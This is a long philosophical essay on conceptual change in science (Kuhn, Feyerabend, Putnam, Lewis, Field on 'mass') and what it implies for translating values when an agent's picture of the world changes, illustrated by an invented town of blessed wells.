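# Conceptual change in science and conceptual engineering as precedents for value translation

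## Concepts, reference and values when the picture of the world changes

Conceptual change is a change in the concepts people use to describe the world, rather than only in their beliefs about it. Historians and philosophers of science took up the topic in earnest after Thomas Kuhn published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962, a book that Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, call a major catalyst. Kuhn argued that scientists on either side of a revolution may use the same word with different meanings. Conceptual engineering is the deliberate counterpart, in which philosophers assess a concept and propose that people revise, replace or drop it.

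Conceptual change in science and conceptual engineering both bear on values, because people use concepts to state what they value. A law may protect a species, and a hospital may promise to treat a patient until death. If biologists change what counts as a species, or doctors change what counts as death, somebody has to work out what the law or the promise now covers. This is an example of value translation, which means taking values stated in terms of one picture of the world and restating them in terms of another.

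An invented case shows why translating values can be hard. A town has twelve wells that its people call blessed because they believe a spirit lives in each. They drink from no others and fine anyone who builds nearby. A chemist arrives, and over some years the townspeople come to accept that there are no spirits. Ten of the twelve wells reach below a layer of sand that filters out a disease-causing germ. The other two have cracked linings and carry the germ. Three wells that nobody ever called blessed turn out to be as clean as the ten. The townspeople valued their blessed wells and have now learned that there aren't any. What should they value now?

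De Blanc (2011) posed the same question for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, but people faced it long before such agents existed.

### The basic terms

An ontology is the set of things and properties that exist according to a theory or an agent's model of the world. The ontology of a household budget includes wages, bills and savings, but not molecules. In the town's ontology, germs have replaced spirits.

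In *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, Carey (2000) offers a working definition of a concept from psychology, as a unit of mental representation roughly equivalent to a single word, such as "animal" or "weight". People use concepts to draw inferences, build explanations and pick things out. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, and De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, sorts their answers into four: ideas in the mind, abstract properties, the meanings of words, or the things in the world that words apply to. The choice matters because the nature of the thing that changes largely determines how it can change, as diSessa and Sherin (1998) point out in *What changes in conceptual change*. If a concept is a set, for instance, one can split it in two or join it to another set. Still, Gouvêa and Brigandt think one can profitably study how scientists use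 a particular concept without first settling what concepts are. That seems right for value translation too, where the practical question is what people do on the basis of a word.

The extension of a word is the set of things to which it applies, and its intension is the conditions a thing must meet for the word to apply. The extension of "sister" is all sisters, and its intension is being female and sharing a parent with someone. Two phrases can have the same extension but different intensions. If the only red house in a street is also the only one with a slate roof, then "red house" and "slate-roofed house" apply to the same building in that street. If the house were painted blue, only "slate-roofed house" would still apply to it.

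Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, kind or quantity in the world that it stands for. A customer who asks for aspirin refers to a particular compound even if they know no chemistry.

A theoretical term is a word introduced by a scientific theory, such as "phlogiston" or "gene". Some of these words enter everyday use. Shoppers look for vitamins on labels, and "vitamin" began as a biochemist's word in a theory about why certain diets make people ill.

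A utility function is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how much an agent values it. A commuter might score a dry journey at ten, a wet one at four and a missed train at zero. The states come from the agent's ontology, so the function can fail when that ontology changes. Suppose the town had scored each year by the number of blessed wells left undisturbed. If "blessed" means "home to a spirit", then once the town stops believing in spirits, every year scores zero whatever anyone does. The rule no longer ranks any year above another and so can't guide action, though it hasn't become false.

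### Five things that can happen to a concept

Most discoveries, such as learning that a well has run dry, change beliefs but not concepts. Carey illustrates conceptual change with the preschool child who insists that cars are alive. She thinks it unlikely that such a child has the adult concept of life and is merely mistaken about cars. The child's concept belongs to a different framework, in which "not alive" doesn't distinguish between dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent, as adults would. Carey counts the child's belief as true, given the concept the child has.

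When the framework does change, five outcomes are possible for any one concept.

- People keep it. Astronomers put the Sun where the Earth had been at the centre of their system, and a solar eclipse was still the Moon passing in front of the Sun.
- They make it more exact. Zoologists gave "fish", a word that had once taken in whales, a stricter sense based on anatomy.
- They split it. Galileo divided speed into average velocity and instantaneous velocity.
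- They merge it with another. Galileo also put Aristotle's natural motion and violent motion together as a single concept of motion.
- They eliminate it. Chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly release.

Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, suspect that the core concepts of a theory change most often by splitting. In addition to Galileo's example, they cite Joseph Black's separation of heat from temperature.

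Some cases don't fit the list well. Carey describes a change she calls reanalysis, in which people keep a concept but alter its structure. For example, weight had been a simple property of a single object, and Newton made it a relation between objects without anyone having to stop using the word. Such a change could matter a good deal for values, perhaps more than many splits would. Someone who values a thing for a certain property, and then learns that it has the property only in relation to something else, may have to start caring about that other thing.

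Elimination also comes in degrees. Gouvêa and Brigandt report two intermediate cases from the work of Philipp Haueis and Rose Novick, philosophers who study scientific concepts with several meanings. Neuroscientists once took the cortical column, a vertical band of neurons with similar functions, to be the building block of the neocortex. Some of their techniques for finding columns proved unreliable in new brain areas, and some of the properties meant to distinguish columns varied too much to do so. The concept no longer organises research but still serves as a warning against old errors, a status Haueis calls retirement. The second case is "homology", the biologist's word for the sameness of parts that descend from a common ancestor. For a while researchers also applied it to genes with similar sequences. Because similar sequences do not guarantee common descent, biologists eventually dropped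 that use and kept the rest, which Haueis and Novick call housekeeping. In their view, scientists tolerate several meanings for a word until the risk of confusion grows serious.

### Three things a translation might preserve

To translate the town's value is to hold something fixed while the ontology changes, and there are at least three candidates.

The town could hold the extension fixed and go on guarding the same twelve wells. Two of them make people ill.

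It could keep the concept's function fixed. People used "blessed" to decide where to drink and where not to build, and to explain why some families stayed healthy. "Clean by the chemist's test" serves all these purposes better, and it applies to a different list of thirteen wells.

The town could instead hold fixed the reason people cared about the wells. If the reason was health, a treatment plant that made every well safe would serve it, and the town could stop sorting wells. But some of the townspeople may have cared about the spirits and about treating them with respect, and neither thirteen clean wells nor a treatment plant would serve that reason. Before the chemist came, nobody needed to know who held which reason, because people would have chosen the same twelve wells for either one.

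In philosophy of science, Brigandt (2010) draws a similar division in *The epistemic goal of a concept*. He gives each theoretical concept three components: its reference; its inferential role, meaning the inferences and explanations that account for the term's successful use; and its epistemic goal, meaning what a scientific community is trying to achieve by using the term. He argues that any of the three can change, possibly without the others, and that all three changed in the history of the gene. Classical geneticists used "gene" to predict patterns of inheritance, while molecular biologists came to use it to explain how genes bring about their molecular products. The things that the two groups called genes overlap heavily but are not identical. Geneticists largely failed to notice this shift in reference when it happened, which is a reason to doubt that a community will know when its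 words have changed reference.

His components match the town's options closely for the extension, fairly closely for the work, and loosely for the reason. An epistemic goal belongs to a research community and concerns explanation, prediction or discovery, whereas a reason for caring may be moral, may differ between neighbours, and may be something the person can't put into words.

### How historians and philosophers study concepts

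Gouvêa and Brigandt survey studies of concepts in physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience and psychiatry, which use a wide range of methods. Friedrich Steinle studied archival sources on nineteenth-century electromagnetism and found that experimenters were often establishing new concepts when one might have expected them to be testing theories. Paul Thagard drew on cognitive science to build a computational model of how scientists weigh one theory against another, which he applied to revolutions in geology, physics and other sciences. Miles MacLeod and Nancy Nersessian observed two systems-biology laboratories and interviewed their members.

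Laura Nuño de la Rosa combined several methods to study evolvability, the capacity of organisms and populations to evolve. Biologists had taken this capacity for granted until the concept appeared around 1990. She interviewed the biologists who had made the concept prominent and some more junior biologists. She also tracked how prominent various terms were over time, and counted how often later articles cited the same two papers together, which shows clusters of research forming and dissolving.

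Scholars also think about concepts through metaphors, and Gouvêa and Brigandt argue that the choice of metaphor affects what they notice. Comparing concepts to evolving species draws attention to how and why they change, while comparing a concept to a patchwork draws attention to its present structure. "Translation" is also a metaphor, and it implies that the new language has something corresponding to the old phrase, which the townspeople who revered the spirits cannot assume.

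De Benedetto sorts philosophers' models of conceptual change by where they locate continuity between an old concept and a new one. Syntactic models locate it in definitions and translations that link the two theories' statements. Semantic models locate it in the structures those statements describe or in what the terms refer to, and cognitive models in mental structures that change by rules. Evolutionary models treat conceptual change as a process of selection. Only pragmatic models centre on scientists' own values and goals, so they come closest to addressing why anyone cared. De Benedetto tests a model by whether it can adequately reconstruct real episodes, such as the chemical revolution. The test is sensible but only as strong as the choice of episodes, and a philosopher usually makes that choice with the model already in mind.

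### What makes a past case informative about values

A past case can teach us something about value translation if we have a record of what people went on to do with the concept and a standard for judging whether they did well. We need the record so that we aren't speculating about what they would have done, and the standard so that we can evaluate what they did as well as describe it.

A concept's survival is a poor standard for judging it. According to Gouvêa and Brigandt, Novick argues for what she calls a neutral theory, in which concepts often acquire several meanings by accident because scientists apply them to a new domain before anyone knows how they will work there. The meanings then stay mixed because separating them would take more effort than it is worth. So a concept's continued use may show only that it does little harm.

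Brigandt has a better criterion for when conceptual change is rational. A change in a concept's inferential role is rational if the new role meets the epistemic goal to a higher degree than the old one did, and a change of reference is rational if it results from such a change. Because the goals change too, he proposes dividing the history into moments *t*₀, *t*₁, ..., *t*ₙ and judging the change from *t*₀ to *t*₁ by the goal scientists had at *t*₀. Judging it by their goal at *t*ₙ would beg the question, since nobody had that goal yet. The changes in the gene concept count as rational by this criterion.

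This procedure is less reassuring for values. Each step in a series can be acceptable by the standard in force just before it, yet the series can end somewhere the people at the start would have refused to go. Brigandt has an answer for the gene: geneticists had already met their first goal, an adequate account of inheritance patterns, when they turned to molecular function. It is hard to think of a moral value whose original goal has been adequately met.

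Several kinds of evidence help show how far the precedents apply to value translation, and they differ in whether they record outcomes, supply a standard for judging them, or both. Philosophical arguments can show which views of meaning and reference are coherent and what each would imply, but they record no outcomes. Formal work can establish exactly when a mapping from one model to another exists, given its assumptions. Historical case studies record many outcomes and usually supply a standard too, which is how well the theories predict and explain. Surveys of working scientists show how far the users of a word agree at one moment. Experiments test how ordinary speakers use a word when the relevant facts change, mostly over minutes and with little at stake.

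Court rulings and the decisions of official bodies provide a smaller and stranger set of evidence. A judge who must say whether an old word covers a new thing cannot wait for the science to settle, has to give written reasons, and decides something the parties care about. These cases are therefore closer to the town's predicament than most of the history of physics is. Their weakness is the standard for judging them, since people who disagree about what the word was for will also disagree about whether the judge got it right.

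## Philosophical arguments that meanings change with theories

No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Mathematicians call such lengths incommensurable, and in 1962 Kuhn and another philosopher of science, Paul Feyerabend, borrowed the word for pairs of scientific theories. Two theories are incommensurable if they lack a common vocabulary or standard into which anyone could fully translate both. If such pairs exist, value translation may fail at the first step, because the new theory may have no words for what people used to value.

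### Feyerabend's argument

Feyerabend attacked an account of scientific progress that he found in the work of Ernest Nagel, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. In that account, a new theory explains an old one when scientists can deduce the old laws from the new. A deduction works only if its words keep their meanings throughout. For example, banks lend money and a river has two banks, but it doesn't follow that the river has two lenders, because "bank" has a different meaning in each premise.

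The argument has four steps.

1. A term in a very general theory gets its meaning from the theory's principles, which govern how scientists use it.
2. When one such theory replaces another, some of their principles contradict each other.
3. So a term that appears in both theories has a different meaning in each.
4. So nobody can deduce either theory from the other, because the words in the conclusion would not mean what they meant in the theory that was supposed to follow.

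According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Feyerabend applied this to "mass", "length" and "time" in Newton's physics and in relativity. He also applied it to "temperature" and "entropy", which appear in both classical thermodynamics and the later kinetic theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules.

Feyerabend's most detailed example in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* is the medieval theory of impetus. Impetus theorists held that a hand throwing a stone gives it a moving force, the impetus, which pushes the stone along until air and gravity use it up. In empty space, with nothing to use it up, the impetus would stay constant, and so would the stone's speed. Newton's first law predicts the same motion, which suggests that the impetus law could be deduced from Newton's theory. Feyerabend tries three ways to deduce it.

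The obvious way to connect impetus to Newton's theory is to equate it with momentum, or mass times velocity. The values match, but impetus is supposed to cause the stone's motion, while momentum is a result of it. Another way is to define impetus as the force acting on the stone. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so the force on a stone moving at constant velocity is zero, but in the impetus theory the stone must have positive impetus to keep moving. The remaining option is to keep both terms unchanged and add a hypothesis that wherever there is momentum there is an equal amount of impetus. An impetus theorist could accept that hypothesis, but a Newtonian could not, because in Newton's theory nothing pushes the stone.

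A critic might object that the second attempt relies on an ambiguity, because "force" means different things in the two theories. Feyerabend welcomes this objection, since a critic who makes it has accepted that meanings changed.

The impetus case is a good one because the two theories agree about how the stone moves, so bad measurements can't explain the failure. It also depends on a weaker premise than step 1, namely that "impetus" is inseparable from the idea that motion requires a mover, which Newton denied. The case of "temperature" is less clear. Feyerabend thought that its correct meaning should come from the physics of molecules, not from how warm things feel or from everyday use. But a person who wants a warm bedroom was already relying on very little physics, and it's hard to see what they lost when the kinetic theory was adopted.

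Where the argument does apply, a utility function written in the old theory's concepts would fail as the town's did when it counted blessed wells. Feyerabend later wrote that an incommensurable successor leaves all of the old theory's concepts with "zero extension", meaning that they apply to nothing.

### Kuhn's version and the case of "planet"

Kuhn came to the idea in the 1940s as a graduate student in physics who could make no sense of Aristotle. He realized that Aristotle's word for motion covered many kinds of change, including growth, decay and movement from place to place. Once Kuhn read it that way, the passages that had looked absurd made sense.

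In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used "incommensurable" for several differences at once. Scientists on the two sides of a revolution disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them. They use old words in new ways. He said they even "practice their trades in different worlds". Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, quotes his example of the laymen who scoffed at Einstein's curved space. Kuhn did not think they were simply mistaken, because they had meant something flat by "space".

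*Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey 1993) traces how Kuhn narrowed the claim over the next three decades. By 1983 he held that most words keep their meanings from one theory to the next, and that translation fails only for a small group of terms that scientists define using one another. "Phlogiston", "element" and "principle" formed such a group in eighteenth-century chemistry.

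Kuhn turned to classification to explain why such groups resist translation. Kind terms such as "dog", "gold" and "liquid" sort things into kinds that a theory states laws about. People often have to learn these terms together, since nobody masters "liquid" without also mastering "solid" and "gas". Kuhn proposed a no-overlap principle, which says that two kinds within one theory share members only if one kind contains the other. Dogs can all be mammals, for example, but no dog can also be a cat. After a revolution, the new theory's kinds partly overlap the old theory's kinds, and philosophers call this taxonomic incommensurability.

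"Planet" was one of his examples. For Ptolemy, the second-century astronomer, a planet was a wandering star, one that shifts position against the fixed stars. There were seven: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The Earth was not a planet, since it stood still at the centre. For Copernicus, a planet was a body that circles the Sun, which made six: Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The two lists share five bodies, and neither contains the other.

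An astronomer therefore can't just add the Copernican concept of a planet to Ptolemy's vocabulary. Mars would be a planet in both senses, so the old concept would lead him to expect it to circle the Earth and the new one to expect it to circle the Sun. He also can't state the new theory in the old words. "Planets orbit the Sun" makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary, because the Sun is one of the planets and would have to orbit itself. Copernicans had to replace the old concept.

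Sankey points out that translation need not go word for word, so a change of meaning doesn't by itself make a term untranslatable. A modern astronomer could replace Ptolemy's "planet" with the phrase "bodies that the naked eye can see moving against the stars, night after night", which picks out his seven well enough. Kuhn allowed that modern language can specify many of the things to which an old term applied, but he denied that doing so translates the term. The phrase identifies the seven bodies but leaves out the claim that they belong together in nature and obey the same laws.

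As with the wells, whether the omission matters depends on why people held the value. A priest who lights a candle for each planet might do so because he loves the seven lights in the sky, in which case the phrase is all he needs to go on lighting seven candles. But if he lights them because he believes the seven share a nature that the Earth lacks, Copernican astronomy has no phrase for what he was honouring.

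### Comparing theories without translating them

Many readers took "incommensurable" to mean "impossible to compare", but Kuhn protested that it had never meant that. The diagonal and side of a square are incommensurable, yet mathematicians can still compare them. The diagonal is about 1.414 times the side, and they can calculate the ratio to any number of decimal places.

Feyerabend agreed that experiments can decide between incommensurable theories, and his example was Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles suspended in a fluid. The second law of classical thermodynamics implies that nothing can go on drawing work out of the heat around it, yet these particles do. To show this directly, a physicist would have had to follow one particle's exact path and measure the minute amounts of heat it exchanged with the fluid, which no experiment could do. Einstein instead used the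 kinetic theory to calculate the statistics of the jittering, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed the calculation. This decided in favor of the kinetic theory over classical thermodynamics, even though in Feyerabend's view the two shared no basic concepts.

Kuhn also needed to explain how a historian can understand a theory that nobody can translate. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), he distinguished interpreting an old theory from translating it into a later language. He thought interpretation was both possible and essential, and translation was neither. The historian learns the old language as a child learns a first one, without translating it, and becomes bilingual. She can then think in Ptolemy's terms or in Copernicus's, so long as she doesn't mix them in one argument.

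This is a good answer for historians, but it helps less with values. A bilingual chemist could learn exactly what the town meant by a blessed well. She would still have to decide which wells to guard, and she would be deciding as someone who believes in germs but not spirits.

### Three objections

Israel Scheffler replied to Kuhn and Feyerabend in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967). He relied on an older distinction between a word's sense (roughly, its intension) and its reference. He argued that two claims can conflict as long as their terms refer to the same things, even if the senses differ. If one astronomer says that Mars circles the Earth and another says that it circles the Sun, they disagree, whatever else they believe about Mars.

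The usual reply is that reference changes too, as it did for "planet". Sankey answers in *Incommensurability and Theory Change* that theories can be compared as long as their reference overlaps. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers both counted the same five bodies as planets, so they could disagree about those. He concludes that the thesis of semantic incommensurability, which concerns meaning, "has collapsed". It probably has collapsed as a reason to think that scientists can't compare theories. But the overlap doesn't settle what the priest should do about the Sun, which was on his list of planets and is not on the new one.

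In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", Donald Davidson argued that the notion of a language nobody could translate into ours makes no sense. Sankey's *Incommensurability* (2006) reports Davidson's complaint that Kuhn describes pre-revolutionary science very well in "our post-revolutionary idiom", which Kuhn should not be able to do if translation fails. Davidson also argued that if we can't translate a string of noises at all, we have as much reason to think it isn't a language as to think it is an untranslatable one. He thought that to interpret other people we have to assume that most of what they say is true, and that we can do this only by translating it.

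These arguments are strong against total failure of translation but much weaker against the local failure that Kuhn later defended. In local failure, the untranslatable terms are part of a natural language that both sides speak. The terms therefore clearly belong to a language, and a historian can explain in ordinary English why the modern vocabulary has no equivalent for them. Sankey adds that people can understand what they can't translate, as anyone who learns a language by immersion does.

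The remaining objection is that the argument relies on too holistic a theory of meaning. If a word's meaning depended on everything in a theory, any correction to the theory would change the meaning of every word in it. An astronomer who revised his figure for the distance to Mars would mean something new by "Mars" and "distance", and so could not disagree with his earlier figure. Dudley Shapere therefore asked whether incommensurable theories could be rivals at all. Defenders reply that the theories conflict over what exists, since accepting the entities in one means rejecting those in the other. Sankey objects that such a conflict has to show up as a conflict between sentences, and that sentences can't conflict unless some of their words share a meaning. He seems to be right, and this is a serious problem for Feyerabend, who allowed the change of meaning to spread to a theory's whole vocabulary.

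Kuhn's later view mostly avoids this objection. Astronomers on both sides meant the same thing by "night", "east" and "angle", so they could predict where Mars would appear and check. But Kuhn still needs a way to tell which beliefs help fix a word's meaning and which do not. The no-overlap principle is his best attempt, but it works only if we can tell which words are kind terms. Mizrahi, in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, doubts that this is easy and asks whether "puppy" is a kind term.

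### Problems that disappear

A scientific revolution can also cause losses unrelated to vocabulary. A problem that was important under the old theory may disappear from the new one, or scientists may come to regard it as unscientific. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss, although Patton uses the name more broadly for the standard beliefs that scientists discard. In Kuhn's example, followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected a theory of motion to explain why bodies attract one another, and many rejected Newton's theory at first because it didn't. When Newton's theory won acceptance, physicists stopped treating the question as legitimate. General relativity answered it more than two centuries later.

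A value can depend on a problem of this sort. Suppose that when a child in the town fell ill, the parents would ask what they had done to offend the spirit of the well, and then make amends. The chemist can tell them which germ the child swallowed, but not what they did to offend the spirit, because that question doesn't arise in her theory. If they cared only about the child's health, they have lost nothing, but if they also cared about making peace with someone they had wronged, they still want to and no longer have any way to find out how.

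Physicists could at least weigh the problems Newton solved against the one he dropped, although Kuhn stressed that the two sides in a revolution never fully agree on which problems count. The parents can't make even that rough comparison, because curing a fever does nothing to settle a debt they believed they owed. The question about gravity came back, which is a reason to keep a record of values that no longer seem to apply to anything under a new theory. It is a weak reason, though, since nobody expects the question about the spirit's anger to come back.

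### How often translation fails

One clear case is enough to prove that word-by-word translation can fail, and impetus looks like such a case. Philosophical argument can't settle how often it fails. Kuhn later said that he had only ever meant to claim "some difference in some meanings of some words".

Mizrahi argues that even this much doesn't follow from a change of reference. Zoologists use "kid" for a young goat and parents use it for a child, yet nobody thinks that zoology and ordinary speech are incommensurable. The example counts against anyone who treats every change of reference as a failure of translation. It doesn't apply to "planet", because nothing is a "kid" in both senses, whereas both astronomers count Mars as a planet.

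Mizrahi's point about evidence is stronger. He says that a handful of episodes can't show that incommensurability is either typical of scientific change or rare. Kuhn drew his examples largely from physics and chemistry, and other episodes look different. William Harvey, who argued in the seventeenth century that blood circulates, knew that it must get from the arteries to the veins. Anatomists already had a word for channels that would join the two, "anastomoses", but Harvey had never seen any and would not assert that they existed. After his death, Marcello Malpighi used a microscope to find them in the lungs of frogs, and physiologists added the old concept to the new theory. Mizrahi does not offer this case as a refutation of Kuhn.

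## Philosophical arguments that words keep their reference

Kuhn and Feyerabend tended to assume that a word refers to whatever fits the description its users have in mind. Sankey points out that reference would then routinely change when theories do, because scientists who replace a theory also replace its descriptions. In the early 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can be badly wrong about a thing and still be talking about it. If they are right, that is good news for value translation, because people could go on valuing the same thing while almost everything they believed about it changed.

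### Fixing reference with a sample

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures, XYZ is indistinguishable from water, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Putnam supposes that one speaker on each planet at that time had exactly the same beliefs, thoughts and feelings. He argues that the speaker on Earth still referred to H₂O and his double to XYZ, so what a word refers to can't depend only on what is in the speaker's mind.

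In Putnam's account, the reference of "water" also depends on a sample. Someone points at a glass and says, "This is water." From then on, a liquid counts as water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Chemists have to find out which liquids are the same, and that may take a long time. Putnam imagines a liquid, XYZ, that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. An English speaker in 1750 might have mistakenly called it "water". A speaker in 1850 would have known better, although the word's reference had not changed. Because the glass might contain gin, Putnam makes the definition conditional on the sample being the same liquid as most of what the community calls "water".

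Most speakers also rely on other people to settle what their words refer to. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms, because others in his community can tell them apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. His main example, gold, involves a value, since most people who wear a gold wedding ring want it to be gold and not just look like it, though few of them could test it. Suppose a couple bought such rings in 1700. When chemists later learned that gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons, the couple's heirs didn't need to translate what the couple had valued, because the couple had always left it to others to say what gold was.

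Kripke calls a name rigid if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which it refers to anything. Putnam thinks "water" is rigid too. On his view, a world whose lakes are full of XYZ has no water in them, whatever its inhabitants call the stuff.

Some philosophers have extended this theory to moral words such as "good". But keeping a word's reference fixed doesn't guarantee that people get what they wanted. Suppose a thirsty traveller on Twin Earth asks for water and is given a glass of XYZ, which quenches her thirst. By Putnam's theory she didn't get water, but she has no reason to complain. The couple, by contrast, would have had reason to complain if the jeweller had sold them something that merely passed for gold.

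### Where samples are not enough

Any sample belongs to many kinds. An explorer who points at a penguin and gives it a name might be naming a species, a genus, birds in general or animals in general. Sankey notes that the explorer can't pick out one of these kinds just by pointing. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether the explorer named the creature as a penguin or as a bird.

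The usual solution is to add a description, such as "this species". Putnam does this himself when he asks for the same *liquid*, and he counts two liquids as the same if they share their important physical properties. Chemists can mostly agree on which properties are important, but agreement is harder when the word expresses a value. The people who first pointed at the twelve wells may have been naming wells with clean water, wells with a sand filter or wells that their ancestors had honoured. Identifying the important property would require knowing why people valued the wells, which nobody knew.

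Scientists sometimes name a thing without having a sample to point at. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) gives examples such as "neutrino" and "quark". Physicists introduced these words for particles they thought must exist to play a certain role, before any experiment had found direct evidence of them.

The causal theory also makes it too hard for a word to refer to nothing. Chemists who talked about phlogiston were in contact with something, so Papineau thinks the theory would make "phlogiston" refer to air without its oxygen. Similarly, "spirit possession" would refer to psychological disturbance. He assumes that neither term refers to anything. By the same reasoning, the "spirit" in a well would be a layer of sand, and the town would have been right that spirits lived there, though this would be little consolation to people who had loved the spirits.

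Sankey adds that reference sometimes changes, as he thinks it did for "atom", "electron" and "gene", so the way people use a word after its introduction must help determine what it refers to. He favours a compromise called the causal-descriptive theory. Contact with samples largely fixes the reference, while a description specifies which kind the speakers meant and allows for the possibility that they meant nothing real. This seems sensible, but it gives up some of the stability that made the causal theory attractive, because if a description helps to fix the reference, changing the description can change the reference.

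### Lewis's definition by role

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, offers a way to name things that nobody has a sample of. Suppose physiologists propose that a gland makes two hormones, A and B. After a meal, the gland releases A, which makes the liver store sugar. During a fast, it releases B, which makes the liver give the sugar up. Nobody has isolated either hormone. Lewis would define the two words as follows.

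1. Write the theory as a single sentence, T(A, B).
2. Replace the new words with variables and claim that something fits them: ∃x∃y T(x, y). In English, there are substances x and y such that the gland releases x after a meal, x makes the liver store sugar, the gland releases y during a fast, and y makes the liver give the sugar up.
3. If exactly one pair of substances fits, let "A" name the x of that pair and "B" the y.

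The sentence in step 2 is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It contains only words people already understood, such as "gland" and "sugar", so the definition isn't circular even though the physiologists introduced A and B together. Kuhn thought that groups of terms defined through one another resist translation, but Lewis's method defines the whole group at once.

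Suppose biochemists later show that two particular molecules, and nothing else, do these jobs. Then A is one of them and B the other. Lewis stresses that scientists don't have to adopt this as a further hypothesis to make their theories simpler, because it follows from what the biochemists found and what the words meant. A doctor who wanted to keep a patient's level of A above some figure now wants the same for the molecule, and nobody had to decide how to translate her aim.

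Lewis says that if nothing fits a theory, its new words name nothing, and he thinks that is right for "phlogiston". But if this rule were applied strictly, most scientific words would name nothing, because theories nearly always turn out to be wrong somewhere. For example, the gland might also release a little A during sleep. Lewis therefore suggests that a word names whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, "if it comes near enough".

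He doesn't say how near is near enough, and this is a serious gap for values. Suppose a spirit is a being that lives in a well, keeps those who drink from it healthy and takes offence when anyone builds nearby. The sand keeps people healthy but does none of the rest. Someone who cared about health might call that near enough, while someone who cared about the spirit would not, and neither would be mistaken about the wells.

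Several things might also fit a theory equally well. Lewis argued in 1970 that the word then names nothing, since scientists can reasonably hope that a good theory will fit only one set of things. On Rudolf Carnap's earlier treatment, the word names one of the candidates, but nothing determines which. To decide between the two views, Lewis proposed finding out what people would say about the theory if they came to believe that several things fitted it. Lewis was right about how they use the words if they would call the theory false, and Carnap was right if they would call it true.

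Lewis also left open whether the current or the original version of the theory defines its words. If the current version always does, their meanings shift slightly with every correction, without anyone noticing. If the original version does, a historian of physics knows more about the meaning of "electron" than a working physicist does. Lewis thought each view defensible despite its drawbacks. An agent might have to choose between them, since what it valued when it first used a word could differ from what the word picks out under its present theory.

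Papineau worries that it is unclear how much a term's definition includes. Most chemists would agree that, by definition, atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, each element has its own sort of atom, and atoms combine in simple whole-number ratios. Papineau thinks nothing settles whether the definition also includes having a nucleus, and that this normally doesn't matter. The shorter and longer definitions pick out the same single kind of thing, so "atom" refers to that kind either way. The difference matters only if the shorter definition fits several kinds of thing or the longer one fits nothing.

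Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, argues that words keep their reference through a change of theory when the possible referents are sparse, and may lose it when they are dense. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5. The bag must hold ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. The possible answers are sparse, so a small error in the weighing does no harm. Mathematical functions are dense, because any function has others as close to it as one likes, and the slightest error in a description picks out a different function or none. Chemical elements are sparse, since no element lies between gold and its neighbours in the periodic table. Mass is a harder case, because relativity supplied two candidates for what the word refers to, and they are almost equal for any slow-moving body.

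### Newton's "mass"

Newton's word "mass" was already ambiguous in one harmless way. A body's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly it responds to gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy*, Newton tested the relation between them by filling wooden boxes with different materials and swinging them as pendulums. The two masses always match, so someone who wants two kilograms of mass never has to say which kind he means.

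Relativity exposed a different ambiguity, between two kinds of mass. A body's proper mass, also called its rest mass, is the same at every speed. Its relativistic mass is its total energy divided by c², where c is the speed of light, and it grows as the body speeds up. At speed v, the relativistic mass is the proper mass multiplied by 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 0.6 of the speed of light, this factor is 1/√(1 − 0.36), or 1.25.

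Near the start of the *Principia*, in a passage that MathPages quotes, Newton defined a body's quantity of motion, now called momentum, as the product of its mass and its velocity. If velocities are expressed as fractions of the speed of light, relativity gives a body with a proper mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 of the speed of light a momentum of 0.75. Its relativistic mass times its velocity is 1.25 × 0.6, which is also 0.75, as Newton's definition requires. Its proper mass times its velocity is only 0.6. On this evidence, Newton used "mass" to mean relativistic mass. But he also held that a body has the same mass however fast it moves, which is true only of proper mass.

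Field (1973), in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*, argued that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newton meant by "mass". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, Newtonians did not use the word to refer determinately to either quantity, and it partially referred to both. A word has this relation, called partial denotation, to each of several things when nothing settles which of them it stands for.

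Nothing in Newton's experience could have settled whether his word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or proper mass. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 km per second, or one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, the relativistic mass of a 1 kg body exceeds its proper mass by about five millionths of a gram.

If a word partially denotes two things, we need a rule for deciding when a sentence containing it is true. Field's rule is to read the sentence twice, taking the word to denote each thing in turn. The sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. The rule gives these results for Newton.

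- "Of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum" is true on both readings, so it is true.
- "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false.
- "A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed" is true only of proper mass, so it is also neither.
- "A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, and momentum is mass times velocity" is false on both readings, so it is false.

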